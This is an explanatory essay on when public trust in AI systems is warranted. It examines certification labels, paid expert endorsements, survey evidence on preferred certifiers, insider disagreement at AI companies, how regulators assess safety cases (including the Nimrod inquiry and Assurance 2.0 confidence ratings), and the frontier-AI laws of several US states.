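OwnYourAI also reports that the certificate helped people rely on the AI appropriately, especially when the AI was unreliable, because they followed its correct advice more often. But appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and a certificate that made people accept more advice of every kind would increase both their correct decisions and their mistakes. If the system is right in 60 of 100 cases and the certificate leads a user to follow it in ten more, chosen at random, the advice will be right in about six of those ten and wrong in about four. Whether she is better off depends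 on how many of the ten she would have got right on her own.

People learn from experience that their trust is misplaced only if they can see mistakes soon enough. If a program misses a patient's melanoma, the patient may not find out for a year, and most people will never see a chatbot help someone build a weapon. Certification labels matter most for systems like these, and their value for such systems depends entirely on the audit.

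### The 2026 case for independent certification

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published a paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues arguing that independent certification should become the main way for AI companies to show the public, buyers and investors that their systems deserve trust. They compared ten existing instruments, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Only the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss study gave the market a strong signal. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

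The proposed scheme would examine systems as people actually use them, because a model that does well in laboratory tests can still do badly in a hospital. Certifiers would keep checking systems after release and would look for benefits as well as harms. They would have to be independent of the AI industry, and their results would have to be comparable across companies. Companies could reach the lowest tier of certification largely with evidence that many responsible organisations already produce, but would need stronger evidence of good outcomes for higher tiers.

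The labelling experiments suggest that many people trust an unfamiliar label as soon as someone describes it favourably. The market-for-lemons diagnosis, in which buyers who can't check quality discount every claim equally, is therefore only partly right about lay people. The public is more at risk from bad companies winning trust too easily than from good companies failing to win it.

The tiers fit Pfeuffer's results, which suggest that people would notice the difference between a high tier and a low one if the label showed the whole scale. If the label just says "certified" in large letters, customers may not ask which tier the system reached. Companies can also choose not to apply, and those with the worst systems have little reason to do so if the public gives unlabelled systems the benefit of the doubt. If the lowest tier relies on documents that companies already have, it will be easy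 to get, and it will separate good systems from bad only if the auditor is willing to investigate beyond those documents and fail some applicants.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that certifiers can fall under the influence of the companies they examine. They want public oversight, open methods and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. The consistency checks matter most for warranted trust because they would expose a certifier that passed systems others had failed. The proposal does not specify who would pay the certifiers. Companies paid for web seals, and an issuer that depends on its clients' fees loses income each time it rejects a client.

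They also consider the objection that buyers may not care about certification, since many choose by price, convenience or brand. They propose building certification into government purchasing, insurance and investment. They cite SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, which became almost compulsory without any law because large corporate customers began to demand it. Corporate demand is a better foundation than consumers' attention, because a corporate buyer can read the audit report behind a label and compare certifiers. However, in a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 27% felt their firm had expertise in responsible AI, and 14% rated their own ability to assess its risks as good.

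Voluntary certification looks weakest for the most dangerous systems, whose makers may have the most to hide. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think it complements regulation and is useful while laws catch up. In interviews summarised by OwnYourAI, experts and lay users agreed that certification should be mandatory for high-risk AI, with tests in real conditions, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. If certification were mandatory, companies could not hide a bad result by not applying, but they could still choose the most lenient certifier unless the government also set the standard.

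In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance objectives. Because the state sets the objectives, certifiers would compete mainly on how they test. A regulator could check their testing by giving several of them the same deliberately flawed system and seeing which ones approve it.

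## Endorsement by experts and institutions

Certification labels raise trust mainly when people trust the issuer. People who cannot check a safety argument themselves therefore have to decide whom to trust, and philosophers have tried to work out when such trust is reasonable.

### When it is rational to defer

People believe many things for which they have no evidence of their own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such a belief can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. A patient may not understand why her cardiologist recommends an operation, but she can have evidence that he is qualified and has examined her properly.

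Hardwig goes further and thinks that where experts exist, a rational lay person should not make up her own mind. She can raise objections, but she has to let the experts decide whether they hold, even if an objection still seems good to her. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A safety case for a frontier model is likely to be similar, since few people could personally check the capability tests, the monitoring software and the company's security.

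Hardwig does allow a lay person to refuse to defer if she has reason to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. An expert's honesty and impartiality matter more to her than to another expert, who can catch a biased colleague by testing the argument itself. If the experts disagree, he thinks she should suspend belief or, if she can't, admit that she is choosing on some basis other than reason.

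Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks she can sometimes do better. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice decide which of two experts to believe:

- the arguments that each of them presents
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### A review that the developer paid for

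Suppose a developer chooses and pays ten outside experts to review the safety case for its chatbot, then announces that they found it sound.

A lay reader usually can't tell whether the premises of the ten reviewers' argument are true or how strongly they support its conclusion. Goldman thinks she might still learn something by watching two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more, although a skilled debater can create the same impression. The reviewers have no opponent, so she has no debate to watch. She would learn more if the developer also published a determined critic's objections and the reviewers' answers.

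Credentials show that established experts in a field accept someone as competent in its methods. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, is some evidence that a reviewer would notice a badly run test. But researchers are still working out how to write a safety case for a frontier model, so no institution is in a strong position to certify that someone can judge one.

The reviewers' interests are easier for a lay person to assess. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may sponsor analyses mainly of drugs they expect to do well. Still, a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

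Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, according to Goldman. Few people can work out when the next solar eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. Nobody can check in this way whether a chatbot has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster. But reviewers could publish predictions about nearer events, such as whether users will get around the chatbot's safeguards within three months. A reviewer whose predictions kept coming true would deserve more trust, though her skill might not extend to rare disasters.

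### Ten endorsements from one test

The value of the ten reviewers' agreement depends on how they reached it. Suppose a reader starts 50% confident that the chatbot is safe, and a reviewer who runs her own test endorses 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that different endorsements justify.

| What happened | Chance of this if the chatbot is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Justified confidence |
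|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer tested it and endorsed it | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Ten reviewers ran independent tests and all endorsed it | 35% | 0.0006% | 99.998% |
| One reviewer tested it, and nine others endorsed it because of her result | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| The same, but each of the nine had a 10% chance of catching a mistaken pass | 90% | 12% | 89% |
| The developer asked five independent reviewers and announced one endorsement | Almost 100% | 83% | 55% |

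In the third row, the nine extra endorsements don't raise the reader's confidence, because those nine people would have endorsed the chatbot once it passed the test, whether or not it was safe. A single reviewer who ran a second test would raise the reader's confidence to 90%. The nine would raise it to slightly less than that if they also looked for flaws in the first test.

The last row shows an 83% chance that at least one of five reviewers will endorse an unsafe chatbot, even when every reviewer is honest. Because the developer can choose which reviewers to cite, an endorsement is hardly any evidence if the reader can't find out how many declined to give one.

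Goldman proves that, in general, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false. How often she agrees with him overall makes no difference. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that agreement between experts who are not independent can sometimes count, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could provide evidence in at least one way. If the nine reviewers had looked at several tests and relied on this one because they recognised that it was well designed, their choice would be a reason to trust it.

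The second row is also too optimistic about real reviewers. Experts in one field learn from the same teachers and papers, as Goldman points out, so ten separate tests may all miss the same danger.

### What people do when they hear that experts agree

Most experiments on expert endorsement concern scientific consensus. Typically, some participants read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others do not. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single reading of such a message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the fact itself by only 0.12. A typical reader therefore estimated the consensus to be higher than about 71%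 of non-readers did, but was more convinced of the fact than only about 55% of them.

Rode et al. (2022) found a similarly small effect on attitudes to climate change (0.09) across 20 experiments with 19,200 participants, and little evidence that the messages backfire with conservatives. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found an effect of 0.47 on perceived consensus, and the effect was positive in every country.

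People largely accept that experts agree, but don't change their own opinions much. Many of them probably held the scientific view already, and others had been hearing about the subject for years. An endorsement might have more influence on opinions of a new chatbot, because few people have had time to form one. But agreement among thousands of scientists, many of whom collected their own data, is far stronger evidence than ten reviews of one safety case. If people responded equally to both, they would trust the scientists too little or the reviewers too much.

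For premise 3, the most useful of these experiments is *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*. Some participants were told that 97% of climate scientists agreed, and others that 63% did. The experiment also used high and low figures for scientific agreement on the safety of genetically modified food. As its title indicates, beliefs shifted with perceived agreement. Developers seldom include such a percentage in their announcements. They name the experts who approved and leave out anyone who refused.

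People can also learn why expert agreement matters. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, recruited over 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs about genetically engineered food or climate change. They first taught participants why a scientific consensus is valuable and how to identify one, then told them what scientists thought. This corrected more false beliefs about genetically engineered food than only reporting the consensus did, but it may not have worked for climate change.

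Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on the safety of a particular AI system, though it would be simple to do. All participants could read that five experts had endorsed a chatbot's safety case. Some could also read that the developer had paid those experts, that they had all relied on one test, or that five other experts had declined to endorse it.

### Whom people want to do the checking

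Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, studied which institutions people would accept as certifiers. Their 404 participants matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. All of them read that AI systems would be tested against the same international standards, and only the tester varied. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for the company itself.

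The government's lead was statistically significant over the commercial auditor and the company, but not over the non-governmental organisation. The preference for government appeared in health and public safety but not in finance or social services. Blösser and Weihrauch deliberately chose a country where trust in government is low. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 6,054 people in five countries trusted universities most to develop and govern AI, and governments and commercial organisations least. People may therefore prefer a government certifier to a commercial one without trusting either very much.

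More surprisingly, participants approved of a company certifying itself about as much as they approved of an outside auditor. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that some people did not understand the difference. An outside audit should normally count for more, because an auditor with many clients has a reputation to lose if it passes a dangerous product. But an auditor that depends on the company's fees may not be independent, and the record of web seals gives some support to this concern. The 16 AI practitioners whom Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* also had mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification, although the credibility of whoever issued a label was among the strongest influences on their trust.

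### Openness, good intentions and performance

What a company says about itself may matter more to people than how well its product works. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had 600 people in Singapore grade five-line descriptions of imaginary AI companies. Each line came in a good, a middling and a bad version. Participants graded 40 companies, and the analysis used the last 27. The table shows how much the good version of each line raised a company's grade compared with the bad one.

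| Bad version | Good version | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Does not explain how its AI works | Explains it fully | +1.82 |
| Does not envision benefits for society or listen to customers | Does both | +1.52 |
| Follows its own internal standards | Follows international standards | +0.62 |
| AI works in standard environments | AI also works in a variety of complex ones | +0.14 |
| Trains its AI on a little public data | Trains it on a little data designed for the task | +0.02 (not significant) |

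Openness had 13 times the effect of performance, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because even the worst-performing AI could do its job in standard environments, while the least open company explained nothing. Prissé and colleagues suggest that participants expected to need the technology only for ordinary tasks. If participants had been told that the worst AI often failed, performance might have mattered much more.

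Participants also never saw an explanation of how the AI worked. They trusted the company more for providing one, whether or not they could have understood it. This is reasonable if outside experts read such explanations and expose the false ones, because a company with something to hide would then avoid providing them. If nobody reads them, a company could earn the same trust by publishing a long document that no one can follow.

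*How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026), a case study of Australian public services, reaches a compatible conclusion. It lists six approaches that support trust, including rigorous testing, "radical honesty" and a benevolent attitude to customers.

In Belgium, however, learning about safeguards hardly changed people's minds. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest ran two survey experiments, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, about three imaginary government projects that used AI to spot potholes, detect tax fraud and follow crowds at events. All participants read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security. Some then read that the government had taken precautions, such as hiring independent data lawyers to supervise the projects, requiring officials to review the AI's output before any decision, or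 arranging to check each project for discrimination.

These assurances made little difference to people's trust, their support for the projects or their willingness to share data. In the second experiment, information about fairness and technical robustness may have helped slightly, but the result was not dependable. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. For example, those who worried about privacy consistently had less trust in the projects. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between her and her mother.

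In Goldman's terms, such people were relying on the government's track record and ignoring its account of the new project. That is sensible if they can't confirm that the lawyers exist or have power. It also means a ministry that protects people carefully gets no more trust than one that doesn't. Kleizen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in interviews. Officials expected technical, legal and ethical safeguards to win trust, while campaign groups judged new projects by what had gone wrong in old ones.

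Differences in experimental design may explain part of the contrast with Singapore. Participants in Singapore graded dozens of companies that differed in only five respects, which made each difference easy to notice. Each Belgian participant read a single description, as people usually do in ordinary life.

### How often the experts agree

An expert's endorsement gives the public little reason to trust an AI system if the expert is often wrong. Nobody has measured how accurately experts judge AI safety cases, because nobody knows which cases are sound. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a related quantity, how often AI safety researchers agree about the quality of research proposals.

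An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers judging each proposal. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

| Which judgements Baig and colleagues compared | How often other researchers preferred the same proposal |
|---|---|
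| All judgements before discussion | 53% |
| Judgements after discussion in which the researcher was strongly confident | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points | 77% |

The first figure is barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues use the last figure as their estimate of human performance, but it covers only cases in which one researcher saw a clear winner. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, though it was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

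Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If each comparison has a right answer, and two researchers are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, agreement of 68% would mean 80%, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. If researchers share a mistaken assumption, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

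*TASTE* probably makes experts look less dependable than they would be in a proper review. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. In 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the text. A reviewer with several weeks to study a safety case should avoid most such errors.

But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and another 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More time would not necessarily settle these disagreements, and safety cases for advanced AI raise the same questions. Experts in other areas also disagree. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56, so one expert's scores accounted for about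 31% of the variation in the other's.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgements with those of the other pair, whom she had not talked to, so the higher agreement after discussion can't be due to partners copying each other. Confidence alone wasn't enough for high agreement, since strongly confident judgements made before discussion matched other researchers' only 59% of the time. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a reader should give more weight to reviewers who judged a safety case separately, then argued about it and said how confident they were. She can't learn whether reviewers did this from an announcement that "experts have reviewed" a system.

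### When insiders disagree

In autumn 2026, people who worked on safety at the leading AI companies publicly disagreed about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, according to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

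These people were partly answering different questions. Someone could agree with Hubinger that today's models are low-risk and with Coxon that the companies are behaving irresponsibly. A safety case for one chatbot mainly concerns the model's risk. A lay person who wants help with a recipe can reasonably rely on the chatbot without judging the companies' conduct, but that judgment is harder to avoid for a voter deciding whether to support stricter laws.

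Experts' interests help somewhat in judging whom to believe. Employees who stay have salaries and careers to protect, while those who resign usually give something up, which makes their warnings more credible. But people also leave jobs because of quarrels or better offers, and Hubinger's estimate was not reassuring even though it came from an employee.

The number of resignations matters too. At a hypothetical company with 100 safety staff, each person has a 1% chance of resigning in protest in a given year if the company is responsible and a 5% chance if it is careless. The chance of at least one such resignation is then 63% if the company is responsible and 99% if it is careless, so news that somebody has resigned is weak evidence of carelessness. Five or more resignations would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that many is 0.3% at the responsible company and 56% at the careless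 one. These figures assume that people decide independently. If four of the five left because they admired the first, their departures would add much less.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. If many did, the remaining staff would probably agree with one another more, but outsiders would have less reason to find that agreement reassuring, because the people most likely to object would have left.

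Hardwig advised lay people to suspend belief when experts are divided. For a lay person in 2026, that would mean not being certain that the companies are safe or that they are reckless. It would not mean treating the risk as zero until the experts agree. If informed insiders consider a disaster a serious possibility, she has good reason to do so too, even though she can't tell whose estimate is best.

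## How regulators judge safety cases

A layperson who can't tell which experts to believe can still have warranted trust if a competent and independent regulator rejects weak safety cases. Airline passengers, for instance, rely on regulators to ground an aircraft if the argument for its safety is bad.

Unlike reviewers whom the developer pays, a regulator doesn't need the developer's next contract, and the law may let it demand evidence or refuse permission. But the public's trust then depends on whether the regulator approves strong cases more readily than weak ones.

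### Arguments written to show that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases. Her best-known objection, made in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that setting out to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes and to interpret what one finds in its favour. Even an honest engineer whose job is to show that a town's driverless bus is safe may test it mostly on dry roads and count a near miss as evidence that the brakes work.

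Regulators could correct for the engineer's bias by reading the safety case sceptically, but Leveson doubts that they do. According to another engineer's summary of her view in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a regulator who reads a safety case slips into the mindset of the people who wrote it and stops acting as their adversary.

Leveson wants regulators to require a specific process instead. In an email to the same thread, she argued that a company following a set process cannot choose which evidence to present. She also wants engineers to design safety in from the start. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk in which she called it futile to try to prove a system safe through hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm.

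Peter Ladkin, a professor who took part in the thread, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft equipment. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aviation, which has its own certification process, and in industries that require safety cases. He sees no systematic bias in how safety case assessors work. His impression is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because people rarely notice confirmation bias in themselves or in colleagues who share their assumptions.

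The fullest reply comes from Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case regime for British offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why the British and Australian regimes so strongly emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks Leveson gives too little attention to the regulator's role. He also points out that detailed rules have the same weakness as safety cases, since a regulator who writes them is in effect promising that whoever follows them will be safe.

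Wilkinson has good grounds to dispute Leveson's claim that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He could find no source for it, and says the published North Sea figures don't support it. But he can't show that safety cases reduced accidents either, because major accidents are rare and many other things influence them. The study he relies on, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. In some companies, writing one was the first time anyone had thought about the operation in such a structured way. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and people who have spent a year on a safety case may be inclined to believe it helped.

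Other defenders concede more to critics. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins proposes a method intended to reduce that risk.

For frontier AI, Leveson's criticism of safety cases is more useful than her remedy, which is for regulators to prescribe a process. They can do that only if somebody knows which process makes a system safe. Wilkinson argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology, and AI changes much faster. Developers will probably go on writing the safety arguments, so regulators have to be able to challenge those arguments.

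### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a 1960s reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The people who wrote the Nimrod's recently completed safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls the inquiry's findings. The original manufacturers wrote the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The manufacturers had failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the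 one that destroyed the aircraft.

Fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not get to. Anyone who had asked how a fire there would be put out would have found the flaw.

A single disaster can't show how common such failures are, and Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too heavily on this one. But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. He concluded that safety cases had given people a false sense of security and become "positively dangerous".

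Auditors did little to help, because they tended to examine how a company had written its safety case rather than what the case said. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them. He wanted the services to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind everyone that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The new name might help an author, but an inattentive official could approve a risk case as easily as a safety case.

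### "Proves nothing"

Interviews with people who write and assess safety cases suggest that paperwork is still a large part of the job. For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and other organisations, mostly in Norway and Sweden. More than 15 of the experts had worked as assessors.

Ten of the 17 organisations explained why they write safety cases, and all ten said they do so to show that they followed the relevant standards and regulations. Stålhane and Myklebust observe that a safety case often serves to clear the developer of blame, with its author acting as the developer's lawyer. One company said that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how its engineers worked.

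A safety case is not a proof, but a description of how engineers worked can be good evidence of safety if they followed a good standard. If thousands of braking systems built to one standard have rarely failed, a regulator has reason to expect the next one to be reliable. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so a developer can show only that it followed its own rules. The regulator still has to find out whether those rules make a model safe.

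A safety case can also go out of date. Thirteen of the 17 organisations wanted to start writing it as early as possible, but only three kept working on it throughout development. Eight said they kept records linking parts of the product to parts of the safety case. Without these records, it is hard to know which arguments an update has undermined. The counts include only what people mentioned in interviews, so the true numbers may be higher. None of the organisations built AI systems, which developers can retrain or update far more often than a railway replaces its signals.

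### Writing down the doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method devised by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for flaws part of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

The developer first builds the safety argument in small logical steps and states the assumption behind each one. It then records "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. A defeater may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence for it, or show that sound evidence doesn't support it. The developer has to refute each defeater or change the system or the argument to resolve it. An unresolved defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, however good the rest of the argument is. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining minor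 doubts are acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues want some of the people looking for defeaters to come from outside the company and explicitly aim to find flaws. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecutor's bias offsets the defence lawyer's. They cite an outside review of an American missile defence system, in which the reviewers discovered that the system might launch a missile by accident. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

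Once the argument has survived this process, the developer can attach a probability to its main claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for one small part of the cyberattack argument, the claim that the company could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days.

| Step | Confidence in the evidence | Confidence in the assumption behind it | Both |
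|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three steps follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the steps are independent, the confidence in the whole claim is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. The seven figures leave doubts of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 1.5. Because this is more than 1, the minimum confidence guaranteed by this method is zero.

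To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven figures, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. This is only a fragment of the argument, and one of its steps requires the company's executives to switch off a profitable product within a day. It is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone 99.3% sure they would do so.

The calculation also penalises thorough developers. If another developer stated 14 assumptions and was 99.3% confident in each, its total would be only about 91%, although the first developer may have relied on the same 14 and stated only half of them. A regulator comparing the two totals would prefer the less careful argument. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most.

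### Whether the ratings are accurate

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway looked for evidence that calculated confidence ratings can be trusted. They examined twelve techniques, all older than the current version of Assurance 2.0. Proponents had usually shown that a technique gave a plausible answer in one example. When Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples, nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible answers. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could replicate.

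One of their altered examples concerned a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, the technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1. They then supposed that the formal verification for one hazard had gone badly wrong. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good results outweighed the bad one. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell much further, to 0.08, even though the system's behaviour had not changed.

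Another technique used the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete as an input. Reducing that input from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the resulting confidence in safety from 90% to 86%. An analyst who was almost certain that the developer had missed a hazard would therefore still have been fairly confident that the system was safe.

Evidence on whether assessors agree is scarce. In an experiment by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students used a five-point scale to rate how strongly premises supported a conclusion. When the same student rated the same argument again, the typical difference was between 0.6 and 1 point, depending on the type of argument. The technique being tested differed from the students' ratings by about as much, but Cyra and Górski had set it up using the same students' answers, which may have made it look more accurate. In another study, 13 of 21 safety experts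 agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but they had only seen a presentation about it.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that Assurance 2.0 escapes these criticisms because it puts numbers only on arguments that have passed a logical review, and because its calculations are conservative. The first reason has some force, since an assessor who follows the method would have to resolve the failed proof before calculating anything. But neither reason shows that the numbers are accurate, and Barrett and colleagues say that researchers still need to confirm that the method avoids the problem. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study, 13 had negative views of such numbers and only one had a positive view.

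Barrett and colleagues tried to make the numbers more consistent by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts in different fields, share their estimates and revise them. The copies put the probability that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a model down at 67%, and the figure varied by only about six points over ten runs. On 100 questions from a public forecasting site, the panel's probabilities also matched what happened better than the human forecasters' did. Those were general questions about world events, though, and nobody has checked the panel's estimates against safety arguments that later held or failed. Low variation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, someone who always reported medium confidence would be perfectly consistent.

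Three tests have been proposed for any method of rating safety arguments. Different assessors should reach similar ratings for the same argument. Different but equally acceptable arguments about one system should get similar ratings. Systems with higher ratings should have fewer accidents. The third test matters most for public trust, but it will take the longest to carry out because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

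### Confidence at a glance

The official who decides whether a model may be released might have no technical training. Barrett and colleagues report that British regulators are short of technical staff and struggle to recruit people with AI backgrounds. They also report that fewer than 1% of new American AI PhDs take government jobs. Regulators may therefore have to rely on a summary of the safety case.

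Barrett and colleagues suggest a summary diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In their example, the calculated confidence is low, which they expect would lead a decision-maker to ask questions. Separate ratings have an advantage over a single score because they show when an argument is weak even if the evidence is strong.

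Diagrams can also mislead. Haddon-Cave has seen safety arguments drawn as diagrams several yards long, and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". He quotes the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observed that elaborate coloured diagrams make their authors and readers overconfident. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing diagrams in randomised trials with the people who will use them. These trials should include a diagram of a bad safety case to see whether officials reject it.

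### What three American states require

Much of this discussion assumes that a regulator receives a safety case, but the main US state laws on frontier AI require other things of developers. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Published safety framework | Reports of serious incidents | Annual independent audits |
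|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |

None of these duties requires a company to submit a safety case. In a framework, a company describes how it intends to assess and limit risks across its models, but it doesn't have to argue that any particular model is safe enough. A company could publish an excellent framework and then release a model after hurried tests that left the main risk unexamined.

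Illinois's audits come closest to an outside check on the safety argument. But if auditors only confirm that a company followed its own framework, they will repeat the mistake of the railway auditors who focused on paper trails. They would learn more by checking whether the evidence for one recent model supports the company's conclusion about it.

A developer can publish a framework, report incidents and hire an auditor without any official deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A Californian who trusts a new chatbot because the state regulates frontier AI may assume someone in government has made that decision. If nobody has, a worse chatbot could have reached her just as easily, so her trust isn't like the airline passenger's.

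### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator who receives a safety case should ask for the strongest argument against it. Squair, a safety engineer, said in the mailing-list discussion that he would trust safety cases more if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and still more if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. Stålhane and Myklebust suggest a "negative safety case" that begins, "The system is unsafe if…". For an AI model, outside specialists should write this case and have access to the model and the developer's test results. The developer should have to answer it point by point.

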